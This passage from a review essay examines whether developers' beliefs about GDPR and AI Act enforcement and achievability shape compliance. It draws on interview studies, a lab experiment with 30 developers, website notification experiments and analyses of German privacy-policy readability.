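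The participants' silence about fines is still weak evidence that fines don't matter. Kempe and Massey noticed that participants sometimes answered as though a regulator were asking the questions. Few people would tell a regulator that they comply only out of fear, or that they don't expect anyone to check. One participant did mention "regulatory risk", but as a reason the company doesn't talk publicly about its privacy work. Kempe and Massey argue that lax enforcement discourages companies from making expensive changes, which is reasonable, but their interviews didn't test it.

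Open-source projects offer a partial test, because their developers usually have little to fear from enforcement. Common licences disclaim the developers' liability for the software, and an authority would normally pursue the company that uses it to handle personal data. Franke and colleagues nevertheless found 15,731 GDPR-related pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers can review before accepting) in 6,513 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. These involved significantly more coding and reviewing than a random sample of other pull requests, and the developers surveyed had mostly negative views of the law. Many developers therefore did laborious work for a law they disliked and that was unlikely to be enforced against them.

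That doesn't rule out an indirect deterrent effect. A company that fears a fine may ask an open-source project for a consent feature, or pay one of its own engineers to write it. The pull requests are also evidence of effort, not compliance, since a project can accept a change that doesn't comply with the law. Franke and colleagues can't tell how many other projects needed such a change and never got one.

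### Where engineers have a choice

Saha and colleagues found that some developers have much more freedom to decide than others. Some received finished requirements from a product owner (the person who decides what a product should do) who had already spoken to the lawyers. Others had to spot privacy problems themselves. The German developer had drawn up a list of planned tools and sent it to the legal department unasked. If this developer had believed that no outsider would ever notice, they might not have made the list, and neither the product owner nor the lawyers would have known that anything was missing.

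Wang and Groth presented participants with hypothetical situations. In one, a team receives a dataset that could make its model more accurate, but nobody knows how the supplier collected the data, and management wants to use it quickly. Several participants said they would resist the pressure and block the dataset until its origin was clear. One participant warned that a dataset from an untrustworthy source becomes "a time bomb". Another, an engineer at a large retailer, admitted that the team might run experiments with the supplier's dataset "just to see if it helps", knowing that this fell short of the GDPR.

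The person who made the time-bomb remark seems to believe that trouble will come eventually, while the retail engineer may think that a small experiment will go unnoticed. But the two could also have the same view of the risk and work under different deadlines. The interviewers could have distinguished between these explanations by asking both people how likely it was that anyone outside the team would find out, and what they would do if the deadline were three months later.

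Personal values also affect these choices. In Wang and Groth's study, one data scientist said they were careful with users' data because they did not want companies to be careless with theirs. Ayalon and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which developers skipped recommended privacy practices that they considered unimportant.

### Workplace culture and the law

If fear of enforcement strongly influenced developers, those in places with strict privacy laws would probably do more to protect privacy. Prybylo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries and compared the influence of regional regulation with that of workplace culture. According to Ayalon and colleagues' summary, culture mattered more than regulation.

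Comparing developers by region is a rather crude way to test the role of beliefs about enforceability. Two developers under the same law can have very different expectations of enforcement, especially in the EU, where the share of cases that end in a fine varies greatly between countries. Many companies also sell the same software everywhere, so a developer in Brazil may be writing code to satisfy the GDPR. Both would make regional law look less important than it is.

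The law may also influence developers through their organisation's culture. For example, a manager who reads about a fine might start to raise privacy in meetings and gradually change what developers think is normal, even if the developers never hear about the fine. Ayalon and colleagues tested this idea with their survey of US developers. Those who rated the GDPR as more important also tended to report a better "privacy climate", meaning they saw their organisation as expecting and supporting privacy work. A better climate was associated with more favourable attitudes to privacy, which were associated with more privacy practices. Perceived importance was also linked to practices directly, not only through the climate.

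The data are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The developers answered every question in a single survey, so Ayalon and colleagues had to assume the order of the steps. A company with a good privacy climate might equally teach its staff that the GDPR is important. The questionnaire's wording is also a problem. One of its statements about the GDPR's importance is that people discuss privacy more often at work since the law arrived, which nearly describes the climate itself.

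If a manager's fear of enforcement improves the climate for everyone on the team, including developers who think the GDPR is unenforceable, surveys of developers will underestimate deterrence. Within a team, doubters would comply as much as their colleagues, but a comparison of managers across companies might show a clear effect.

### The doubters these studies miss

Saha and colleagues accepted only developers who were working on a project that needed a privacy policy and who knew that it needed one. Wang and Groth chose people with some experience of compliance demands. Franke and colleagues wrote to developers who had worked on GDPR-related changes, although most respondents came through Twitter and Reddit. These choices make sense for studies of how people do compliance work, but a developer who decided in 2018 that nobody would enforce the GDPR, and has ignored it since, would have little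 chance of taking part.

Interviewing only developers who have done GDPR work could hide a strong effect of doubt on compliance. Suppose that 100 developers doubt that the GDPR is enforceable and 100 don't, and that 20 of the doubters and 80 of the others have done any GDPR work. Researchers would then choose their interviewees from 100 experienced developers, of whom only 20 are doubters. Those 20 are also unusual, because they did the work despite their doubt, perhaps for a customer or out of concern for users. The researchers may well conclude that doubt makes little difference, because they left out the 80 doubters it affected most.

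Companies can also drop out of the group being studied. Franke and colleagues note that hundreds of websites blocked all European users when the GDPR took effect. Some owners may have strongly believed the rules would be enforced and seen leaving the market as the cheapest way to avoid a fine. A survey of companies that still serve Europeans would miss these owners, even though their belief led to a more drastic change than installing a new deletion system.

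### When fear improves the paperwork

Expecting enforcement can also lead a company to protect itself rather than its users. An architect at a large British media company told Saha and colleagues that the lawyers and the privacy team mostly want to make sure nobody can criticise the business. Other developers had the impression that legal teams check for legal risk but not whether privacy protection works, and that they deliberately word privacy policies broadly. This makes sense if the company expects complaints, because outsiders can read its privacy policy but can't see its servers. A company that fears a fine may therefore improve its policy first and keep the old location records.

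The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. These assessments may suffer from the same problem. In noyb's 2025 survey, 82% of the data protection staff at companies responsible for such decisions said that current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. If they are right, many of these assessments are symbolic compliance. The cause is unclear. Managers may expect that no authority will ever read the assessment closely, or they may have promised customers the product before anybody assessed it.

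Expecting an audit can prompt teams to do real compliance work, but sometimes only temporarily. A compliance specialist told Wang and Groth that once the lawyers had approved a design, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review. An engineer said the team mapped where its data came from only "when something goes wrong". A researcher who visited such a team just before a review would find better compliance than one who visited six months later, even if the team's estimate of the yearly risk had not changed.

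Wang and Groth also asked participants to imagine a regulator requesting evidence that their training data met the legal requirements. Many admitted they would struggle to produce all the documents. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month", not what had happened at every step. Yet most of the 14 participants had named outside pressures such as audits, legal duties and fines as reasons for their work. They attributed the gaps largely to records scattered across teams and to tools that track what changed in a dataset but not why the company was allowed to use it. A data scientist at a large bank spent weeks every year turning technical records into a 200-page compliance report.

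## When developers doubt that a rule can be met

Threatening another inspection would probably not have filled the gaps in the records of Wang and Groth's participants. Some developers want to follow a rule but think they can't, which is a doubt about achievability. The fitness-app developer might find the deletion rule too vague, because the GDPR doesn't say how many months the app needs a location record. Deletion might also cost too much if copies of the records sit in 40 systems, or seem technically impossible if the backups are on storage that nobody can edit.

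Developers who doubt that a rule can be met can be sincere but wrong. For example, a team that encrypts each user's records with a separate key can make them unreadable, even in backups, by destroying the key. A developer who doesn't know this method may well call a rule requiring deletion impossible to meet. Grover argues in *Encoding Privacy* that researchers should study whether compliance is achievable, and not only the social setting in which developers work.

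### From legal text to working code

Before a rule can change any software, somebody has to interpret the legal text and write a specification, which is a precise, testable description of what the software must do. Developers then write the code, and the company keeps evidence that it works. For the location records, the specification might be "delete every record older than 12 months from the live database and the backups", and the evidence might be a log of deletions.

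Engineers can misinterpret a rule because the law often sets no numerical threshold. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but gives no maximum error rate. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that engineers tend to pursue as much precision as possible, while the law requires data to be accurate enough for their purpose. An engineer who thinks the rule requires perfect data will conclude that nobody can meet it.

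A specification can leave something out, such as backups, and it may also have to reconcile two laws. The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be complete enough for their purpose, while the GDPR allows a company to use only the personal data it needs. A team that collects more data to represent older users fairly may worry that it is collecting too much.

Developers can break a rule while coding without doubting it, as some did when they misconfigured ready-made code in children's apps. Alomar (2022) found in *Developers Say the Darnedest Things* that most developers of such apps put a lot of trust in the app stores' checks and considered an app compliant once a store had accepted it.

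Collecting evidence of compliance is often the least developed step. In *From Obligation to Specification*, Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects. None reported collecting this evidence automatically. Many relied on checklists, tables and wikis.

If a team has an 80% chance of getting each of the four steps right, its chance of getting all four right is about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). By the reasoning used earlier for a system with a 50% chance of success, a €200,000 deletion system is then worth buying only once the risk of a €5 million fine reaches nearly 10%, compared with 4% if the system were certain to work.

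### Thirty developers and three privacy tasks

Horstmann and colleagues observed developers at work instead of asking them about it. They invited 30 professional software developers to a laboratory in Germany and gave them up to five hours to work on a health app, in which patients book appointments and doctors look up records. Three of the tasks raised GDPR problems:

- A user wanted their account deleted. The developer had to remove the data from the backups as well as the live database.
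- Doctors wanted to search for past treatments of a disease. The search had to hide the records of other doctors' patients, or at least their identities.
- The company wanted to email advertisements to users. The app had to check that each user had agreed to receive them.

Horstmann and colleagues randomly assigned the developers to three groups of ten, which differed only in what they were told about privacy and whether they could ask for help.

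| Group | Help with privacy | Fully compliant solutions | Developers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None, and no mention of privacy | 1 of 30 | 1 of 10 |
| Prompted | An instruction to comply with privacy rules | 3 of 30 | 3 of 10 |
| Expert | The same instruction and a chat with a privacy expert | 7 of 30 | 5 of 10 |

Of the 90 solutions, 11 complied fully. The counts of 3, 6 and 8 for the three groups in the study's abstract include partly compliant attempts. The groups rank as one would expect if reminders and advice help, but they are tiny. Even if the expert made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 1 in 10 and 5 in 10 would occur by chance about 14% of the time.

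The other 79 solutions may have failed because the developers couldn't comply or because they didn't care enough. Lack of ability clearly played a part. Only 58 of the 90 attempts produced the feature that the task asked for, which means many developers were struggling with the programming before they got to privacy. In interviews afterwards, 14 developers mentioned inexperience with the technology and six mentioned inexperience with data protection. The search task had the most compliant solutions, six, and five of those reused a permission system already in the app. Only two developers built the consent check for the emails, which they had to write from scratch.

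Six developers saw a privacy problem in the search task but weren't sure how to solve it, or whether anyone could. Since six participants did solve it, the doubt reflected the developers' own knowledge more than whether the rule could be met.

Other results suggest that motivation or habit mattered too. In the interviews, 28 of the 30 developers said that doctors shouldn't be able to see every patient's data, and 22 mentioned consent as the way to make the emails compliant, but far fewer had acted on this. Ten pointed to problems in the existing code that they didn't consider their job to fix, and one said "it's not my fault". Only four of the 30 searched online for anything about privacy. But the interviewers asked about the privacy problems in each task, so some developers may have noticed them only in hindsight.

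The expert group shows most clearly how ability and motivation mix. Only four of its ten members contacted the expert. Those four produced five compliant solutions in 12 attempts, while the other six produced two in 18. The advice may have helped, or the developers who cared most about privacy may have been the ones who asked. One person who didn't ask was afraid of asking too much, and the heaviest user of the chat apologised for "bugging" the expert. Developers can therefore feel they are on their own even when their company employs a privacy specialist.

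The developers in the study also rated how confident they were that their solutions complied, which comes close to measuring a belief about achievability and behaviour in the same people. The eight who were moderately confident averaged 0.75 compliant solutions out of three, counting partially compliant ones as half. The seven who were slightly confident averaged 0.21, less than the twelve who weren't confident at all. The only extremely confident developer had none. So confidence was a poor guide to compliance here. The developers also rated finished work, so their ratings can't show whether doubt beforehand made anyone give up.

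The experiment didn't test fear of enforcement, since nobody faced a penalty and every developer received €315. But one participant said that in real life they would rather pass such tasks to someone else than risk prosecution over a small mistake. A bigger threat may just give developers who don't know how to comply more reason to avoid the work.

### Who is ready for the AI Act?

The studies of AI developers published in 2026 contain opinions and plans but no checks of anybody's software. Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work with data for machine learning, mostly in November 2024. They didn't ask whether respondents complied with the law, because people might not answer honestly. When asked which features they wanted in their tools, 69 respondents chose automatic checking of data and 68 chose support for regulatory compliance. These answers suggest that many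 practitioners would like help, but they don't show that practitioners think a rule can't be met without it.

Practitioners who worked with a legal team were, on average, familiar with 3.8 aspects of handling personal data lawfully and felt responsible for 2.4, compared with 1.9 and 1.3 for the others. Part of this gap probably arises because large companies and heavily regulated industries can afford lawyers and also have other reasons to train their staff.

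Teams that worked on representing different groups fairly in their data were more likely to report unsolved problems with bias (r = 0.58), and teams that used privacy-protecting technology were more likely to report unsolved privacy problems (r = 0.53). Wang and colleagues think teams adopt these practices where the problems are most visible or hardest to solve. People who do the work may also discover how difficult it is. Doubts that a rule can be met could therefore be most common among the teams that try hardest, and a survey might find that doubters have better safety practices than others.

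In early 2026, Lai and colleagues asked more directly about the AI Act. Of their 15 respondents, 14 considered the Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects, and 12 named legal and liability risks as a main concern about non-compliance. Yet only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented and monitored its internal requirements. Seven spent less than ten hours a month working out what regulations require and checking that projects comply. Respondents said they had too little capacity alongside daily delivery pressure and were unsure what the Act's provisions mean for a particular project. These answers could come from a group that takes the law seriously but doubts it can comply, or from one that says the law is important but spends its time on other things.

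Samples of this size can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. In Lai and colleagues' survey, six of the 15 respondents, or 40%, were trying out measures or adapting their processes. Even if the respondents had been picked at random, the true share could plausibly be from 20% to 64%. In Wang and colleagues' larger survey, 41% named missing documentation as a challenge, and the equivalent range is 34% to 48%. Neither sample was random, since both teams recruited partly through their own contacts, and people with no interest in regulation probably ignored the invitation. Comparisons within the smaller survey are even less reliable. Respondents working on high-risk systems scored 40 out of 100 for readiness and the others scored 60, but the high-risk group had only five people.

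### Requirements that look useless

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied how one small AI company dealt with the Act. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, which gave the study unusual access but also gave colleagues a reason to be polite. Jarvers extracted 14 requirements from the legal text. In November 2025, eight staff (seven engineers and developers and one product owner) spent 90 minutes comparing these requirements with their current work, suggesting ways to meet them, and plotting each suggestion by impact and effort.

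The team liked the requirement to keep automatic logs because it already wanted better records for investigating customers' error reports. It found it already met the requirement to tell users when they are dealing with an AI. But it rated technical documentation and formal risk management as a lot of effort for little impact. Developers said the documentation had "negligible" benefit beyond compliance, and saw the formal risk process as something for auditors that wouldn't improve their own work.

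These developers doubted that writing the documents was worthwhile, but they didn't say it was impossible. Their doubt is closer to response efficacy in protection motivation theory. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that such requirements invite box-ticking, or symbolic compliance. This is plausible, but the evidence is how the staff rated and discussed the requirements. To confirm it, somebody would have to compare the finished documents with the product and see whether the team ever used them.

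A team can also comply only superficially because it lacks the time to do better. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on the fairness, privacy, safety and transparency of AI. Many practitioners in these studies worried that a lack of staff and time was turning their reviews into a formality. More than 100 of the studies also reported that policies, guidelines and tools were too abstract for day-to-day development.

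Vague laws can even reward symbolic compliance. Deng and colleagues describe Edelman's legal research on how US companies responded to anti-discrimination law. Because the law was ambiguous, companies set up formal personnel procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of diligence even where practices hadn't changed. An AI company that can't tell what "appropriate" risk management means might likewise write a long risk report. If inspectors accept the report, the company has no reason to find out whether its product is safe.

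Symbolic compliance is therefore most likely when people expect an inspection but either doubt that they can meet the rule or see no point in it. People who expect no inspection can skip both the rule and the paperwork.

### What postponement does to doubt

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems should make those duties easier to meet, though it may also make people doubt them more.

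A company that has seen one deadline postponed may delay preparing because it expects another postponement or lighter duties. Suppose preparing now costs €200,000. Waiting would cost €240,000 if the rule stays the same, because the work would be rushed, but only €100,000 if legislators simplify the rule. A company that puts the chance of simplification at 20% expects waiting to cost €212,000, so it prepares now. If the postponement raises its estimate to 40%, the expected cost of waiting falls to €184,000, so it waits. It may do so even if it is certain that the authorities will punish every breach once the rule applies.

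Opinions differ on how much the amendment simplified the rules. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview from a research project, it reduced the obligations of smaller organisations. Some of those that waited will therefore have saved money. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mostly gained time. A developer who agrees with Raposo will expect much the same difficulties in 2027.

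Missing guidance adds to the doubt. The Act promises small companies a simplified form for their technical documentation, but it wasn't available eighteen months after enactment, according to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos. Small companies didn't know whether to write full documentation or wait for the form. National governments were late too. 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervision, which was due in August 2025. These delays can add to both kinds of doubt, because compliance looks harder without the form and punishment looks less likely without an authority in place.

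Whether companies paused their preparations is unclear. The workshop and Lai and colleagues' survey both took place before the amendment passed, and neither followed the same companies from before the delay to after it. The start-up in the workshop kept working while it waited for the simplified form, and planned to draw diagrams of its system before the form arrived. But it was keener than most, since its managers had chosen to prepare even though its products weren't classed as high-risk.

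A pause wouldn't prove much by itself, because a company with 16 more months can sensibly start later and still comply on time. A better test would compare the delayed high-risk duties with the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, which have applied since August 2026. Researchers could count the hours the same companies spent on each before and after the amendment. If work on both fell, the delay may have damaged confidence in the whole law. If only the high-risk work fell, companies may just have rescheduled it, and the researchers would have to check again in late 2027.

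### Using a future rule to win a budget

Deng and colleagues' review, dated August 2026, contains contrary evidence. Practitioners often used regulation, including rules that nobody was enforcing yet, to persuade their managers to pay for responsible-AI work. They presented the work as a condition of selling in regulated markets rather than an optional ethical project. This argument worked especially well in companies that already had legal and compliance departments, and the prospect of regulation often led companies to create new roles and write internal policies.

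This matters because resources were the main complaint in the same literature. More than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. An engineer who thinks a regulator will never visit can still cite the coming AI Act when asking the finance director for more staff. If the director approves two more people, the team can meet requirements it had thought it couldn't.

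Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is practitioners' own accounts of what persuaded their managers. Those who won a budget may credit the law when a customer's request had more influence. Deng and colleagues also stopped collecting studies in August 2025, almost a year before the postponement. An engineer who warned the board about the August 2026 deadline may find it harder to get money for the December 2027 deadline, especially if the warning now looks like a false alarm.

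### Telling this doubt from doubt about enforcement

Guidance and tools should help with doubts about whether a rule can be met, and inspections should help with doubts about whether it can be enforced. The experiment proposed earlier tests both inspection letters and practical help, so it could show which doubt is holding teams back. The invented figures below show how many teams out of 100 comply in each group.

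| What holds teams back | Neither | Letter only | Help only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They expect no inspection | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| They can't see how to comply | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Both doubts at once | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, a regulator that tried inspections alone and then guidance alone would conclude that neither works. Auditors would have to check the software itself, because teams that can't comply might respond to a letter by improving only their documents. Real results would be less clear, since an inspector may explain a rule while enforcing it, and practical help also makes compliance easier.

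Horstmann and colleagues' experiment already has a version of the "help only" group. Another laboratory could repeat the experiment and add a group whose members get no expert but earn an extra €300 if their code passes a privacy check. If many more of them complied than in the prompted group, the developers must have been able to do the work but lacked a reason to. If the bonus made no difference but expert advice did, lack of ability would be the better explanation.

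One extra survey question can help show whether a developer knows how to comply: "If you knew that an inspector would check this next month, what would you do?" A developer who describes a day's work on the database and the backups knows how to comply, and may be putting it off because no inspector is coming. One who answers "ask the lawyers what the rule means" needs guidance first.

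## What organisations did when the risk of enforcement was raised or differed

Asking developers about an imaginary inspector only reveals what they say they would do. To observe behaviour, researchers can tell an organisation that somebody has noticed its breach, then check whether it fixes the problem. They can also compare companies before and after a law takes effect, or under stricter and laxer authorities. Hardly any of these studies measured what people in the organisations believed about enforcement, so a change in belief is at most a plausible explanation of the results.

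### Letters to website owners

Many websites use Google Analytics, a free service that shows owners how many people visit and what they look at. Unless the owner turns on the IP anonymisation setting, Google stores each visitor's full IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A German court ruled in January 2019 that leaving the setting off violates data protection law, and the German authorities agree. Maass, Stöver and colleagues chose this fault for an experiment (*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, 2020) because outsiders can detect it with certainty and owners can fix it easily. They scanned about 1.3 million German websites and found the fault on 12.7% of them.

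The experiment covered 4,754 of these websites, run by 4,594 owners. A random control group received no message. The researchers varied three features of the messages to everyone else, again at random:

- **Medium:** a letter or an email.
- **Sender:** a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group.
- **Framing:** the fault harms visitors' privacy, or it violates the GDPR, or it violates the GDPR and could lead to a fine of up to 4% of yearly turnover.

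A program then visited every website four times a day. The table shows how many owners had still not fixed the fault after about five weeks.

| Message | Still unfixed | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | |
| Harms privacy | 69.6% | 23.4 points |
| Violates the GDPR | 56.6% | 13.0 points |
| Violates the GDPR and could lead to a fine | 50.1% | 6.5 points |

Telling owners about the problem at all made the largest difference. In a survey after the experiment, only 12.7% said they had known that the anonymisation was missing, and 19.5% hadn't known that their website used Google Analytics. Owners who were unaware of the problem weren't knowingly taking a risk, although a stronger fear of inspection might have led them to check their websites sooner.

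Citing the law made a difference of 13.0 points, twice the 6.5 points from adding the fine. These figures don't separate respect for the law from fear of punishment, because some of the 13.0 points could be deterrence. Owners had heard a lot about GDPR penalties by 2019, so the name of the law may have been enough to worry them. Some of the effect could also come from a sense that the law is compulsory, or from web agencies giving legal problems priority over other requests. The 6.5 points measure the effect of stating the maximum penalty to people who had just read that they were breaking the law. The message gave them information about the size of the fine but none about its probability, which is also part of the expected-penalty formula.

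Compliance was also very easy. Of the owners who fixed the fault, 36% did so by removing Google Analytics, and several told the researchers they hadn't looked at its data in years. A slight worry or a mild sense of duty is enough to make someone delete a tool they don't use. The same letter would probably have much less effect if compliance required a €200,000 deletion system.

### Whether the sender could carry out the threat

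The average effect of the fine hides a large difference between senders. These are the shares of owners who had still not fixed the fault about five weeks after receiving a letter:

| Sender of the letter | Harms privacy | Violates the GDPR | GDPR and fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private citizen | 69.2% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Computer science group | 68.5% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| Law group | 62.5% | 55.6% | 39.4% |

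When the law group wrote, mentioning the fine reduced the unfixed share by 16.2 percentage points. For the other senders, the reduction was less than 3 points, well within the margin of error. In the emails, the reduction was 13.3 points for the law group and almost zero for the others.

Maass and colleagues suggest that owners considered whether the sender could and would do something if they ignored the message. This fits deterrence theory, but owners also rated the law group's messages as the most trustworthy, so they may simply have believed its account of the law. It is harder to explain why owners who heard from the private citizen, whose messages were trusted least, fixed the fault about as often as those who heard from the computer scientists. In Germany a competitor can send a company a formal warning about a legal breach together with a bill for the costs, and a letter from a stranger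 may have looked like the first step towards one. Maass and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on this. They could have asked owners how likely they thought legal action was if they ignored the message.

A month after the first letters, every owner who had heard from the law group and done nothing received a reminder that, by mistake, mentioned fines even if the first letter hadn't. Of the owners whose first letter had also mentioned fines, 54.7% had still not fixed the fault 24 days later, compared with 68.5% of those whose first letter had cited only the GDPR and 70.4% of those whose first letter had been about privacy. Threatening a fine in the reminder therefore didn't make up for leaving it out at the start. Some recipients may have recognised the letterhead and not read the reminder. If so, some people may also not notice when an authority that starts gently becomes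 stricter.

In the survey after the experiment, 54 owners explained why they hadn't fixed the fault, and 20 of them said they didn't know how. The setting is easy to get wrong. In the common version of Google's code, a developer has to write "anonymizeIp" with a lowercase p. With a capital P, the website shows no error and Google goes on storing full addresses. The researchers offered a free tool that checked whether a repair had worked, and owners of almost half the notified websites seem to have used it. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the websites that had become compliant had the fault again, probably because leaving a setting on takes no effort.

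### Emails on a much larger scale

Utz, Michels and colleagues, in *Comparing Large-Scale Privacy and Security Notifications*, tested whether automated emails could also get website operators to fix more complicated faults. In November 2021 they emailed the operators of 127,172 websites. Most of the websites had a privacy fault, such as having no privacy policy, or letting advertising companies store cookies (small files that can identify a returning visitor) without asking for consent. Others had a security fault, a publicly accessible folder of source code that might contain passwords. Half of the emails, chosen at random, warned of penalties such as fines, and a control group heard nothing until late December.

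The effects were tiny. Among websites that used such cookies without a consent notice, 97.6% of the control group still had the fault a week later, compared with 96.7% of those sent an email without a warning and 96.2% of those sent one with a warning. One reason is that many emails didn't arrive: another mail server accepted at least one message for only 55.5% of the websites. Even if these websites accounted for the whole 1.4-point improvement, the improvement among them would be only about 2.5 points. Among websites that an email had reached, Utz and colleagues found no detectable difference between messages with and without a warning.

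This result is closer to that of the letter experiment than Utz and colleagues suggest when they contrast the two. Even their emails without a warning explained which privacy law the website was violating, so they correspond to Maass and colleagues' message about the GDPR rather than the one about privacy. When the computer science group sent such messages by email in the letter experiment, adding a warning of fines reduced the share of websites left unfixed only from 62.4% to 61.0%. Utz and colleagues also wrote as researchers, mainly from an information-security institute, and said that the emails were part of a scientific study. In both experiments, a warning of fines had little effect when it came by email from people with no obvious power or wish to impose them.

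The warning may also not have changed what people believed. Of the 74 survey respondents with a privacy fault, 38 had already known about GDPR fines. Another eight had received an email with a warning but still said they were unaware of the fines, although four of these had received a warning only about the separate rules on cookies. But of the 47 respondents asked how the fines had influenced their decision, 13 said the fines were a motive and 13 said they weren't. Six of those who gave fines as a motive had received an email that didn't mention them. These answers are compatible with the view of most data protection officers in noyb's survey that fines influence companies, but only 212 people completed the questionnaire, two thirds of them about the security fault.

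Another 15 of the 74 thought the GDPR didn't apply to their website, so a warning about enforcement would have meant little to them. Some thought this because they were in the UK, though the UK has kept the same rules since leaving the EU.

Companies may respond better to a notice when the sender can make a credible threat. Utz and colleagues describe a campaign from May 2021 in which noyb notified more than 500 companies about unlawful consent notices and aimed to file complaints against them. The companies fixed 42% of the individual violations within 30 days, but 82% of the companies still had at least one. Without a control group, it's hard to say how many of these violations would have been fixed anyway.

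### A rule that is easy to check and one that isn't

A law can contain some rules that an authority can easily check and others that it can't. If companies think about enforcement, they should put more effort into the rules that are easy to check. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) tested this on privacy policies. The GDPR requires a policy to disclose certain facts, such as the legal basis for using people's data, and to do so in "clear and plain language". An official can quickly check whether a policy discloses these facts, but whether its language is clear is a matter of opinion.

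They first worked out what a calculating firm would do. In their model, a privacy policy is worth v to the firm unless someone challenges it, and meeting each requirement costs k. An authority that checks both requirements notices missing disclosures with probability D and unclear language with the lower probability R. If it notices either failure, the firm ends up with nothing. The example below uses invented values of €100,000 for v, 90% for D and 60% for R.

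| The firm meets | Expected value | If k is €30,000 | If k is €40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | v − 2k | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Disclosure only | (1 − R)(v − k) | €28,000 | €24,000 |
| Readability only | (1 − D)(v − k) | €7,000 | €6,000 |
| Neither | (1 − D)(1 − R)v | €4,000 | €4,000 |

If meeting each requirement costs €30,000, the firm does best by meeting both. At €40,000, it does best by disclosing everything and risking enforcement over readability. The best choice changes when the cost per requirement, k, equals Rv / (1 + R), which is €37,500 here. Writing clearly but leaving out the disclosures is never best, because the authority is more likely to notice missing facts than unclear writing.

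An authority with a small budget may be able to check only one requirement. If it always checked disclosure, firms would ignore readability, and the authority would do better to check that instead. Its best strategy is to choose at random, so that firms have to worry about both. But it then checks each requirement less often, and the firm in the example meets both only if k is below about €26,500. A firm with costs of €30,000 would therefore meet both requirements under a well-funded authority but only one requirement under a poorly funded authority.

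The model assumes that the authority always checks something and notices failures more than half the time, which is far from how GDPR enforcement works. With realistic odds of being caught, fear of a challenge might not justify meeting even one requirement. The model is more useful for predicting which rule firms will neglect than how many will comply.

To test the prediction, Ganglmair and colleagues collected 585,329 versions of privacy policies that 75,683 German firms had posted between 2014 and 2021. Most firms of known size had fewer than ten employees, so the owner probably often decided about the policy. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the policies covered about 63% more topics and contained about 118% more text of the kind the law requires. These figures are converted from the study's logarithmic coefficients. Ganglmair and colleagues reported about 50% and 80% because they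 read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes.

Readability didn't improve. The main measure was the German version of the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is 180 minus the average number of words per sentence, minus 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. The score fell by about 4%, roughly the effect of adding one and a half words to every sentence. A second index showed an improvement of 0.4%. In a follow-up, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026) tried 33 readability formulas and found that the policies had become harder to read on 22 and easier on seven. The German text of the GDPR is itself harder to read than the policies were before it, scoring 8.8 on the Flesch scale against their average of about 36.

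The result matches the prediction, but firms that never thought about enforcement could have produced it too. A policy that has to explain legal grounds, storage periods and the right to complain will contain longer words than one that doesn't. Gambato and colleagues found that policies used to become easier to read towards the end, but after the GDPR the later parts became harder. Firms may have polished the opening because more people read it, or the new legal disclosures may come later in the text. A fairer test would compare how clearly firms explained the same fact, such as how long they keep data, before and after 2018.

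Ganglmair and colleagues therefore also checked whether firms with more reason to expect scrutiny wrote more clearly. They had no count of earlier German cases by industry, so they used the UK regulator's cases and assumed that German authorities would watch the same industries. Readability fell by 3.2% in the industries with the most cases per firm and by 4.5% in those with none. But it fell most, by 4.8%, in the industries in between, which a simple effect of scrutiny does not easily explain.

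### Better-funded authorities

Germany allows a more direct comparison because its 16 states enforce the GDPR through separate authorities with very different budgets. Firms in Berlin and Bavaria have the same duties, so the text of the law can't explain any differences between their policies.

Larger budgets made no detectable difference to disclosure, as one would expect if firms already assume that any authority can check it. They were associated with a slightly smaller fall in readability after the GDPR. With an extra €10 of budget per firm, the estimated fall was about 4.0% instead of about 4.2%. This result is uncertain because it passes only a lenient statistical test and the second readability index shows no such effect. The same estimates link larger budgets to slightly less readable policies in general, and that link is stronger than the link with a smaller fall after the GDPR.

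Comparing individual states doesn't support the argument much either. According to Gambato and colleagues, readability fell almost twice as much in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, in the northeast, as in Rhineland-Palatinate, in the southwest, even though authorities in the north and northeast tend to be better funded than those in the southwest. Berlin, which has one of the best-funded authorities, had one of the smallest falls, but Bremen and Hamburg, whose authorities are also well funded, were in the middle.

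Budgets may matter little here because few people know them. A small shop owner in Bremen is unlikely to read the state's spending plans, and surveys of crime and punishment suggest that most people's estimates follow official figures poorly. A larger budget might still change behaviour if it led to visible activity, such as letters or inspections. A researcher could ask firms in each state how likely they think it is that their privacy policy will be checked. If the answers didn't differ between states with well-funded and poorly funded authorities, firms' beliefs could hardly explain any difference in their policies.

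### Trackers before and after the GDPR

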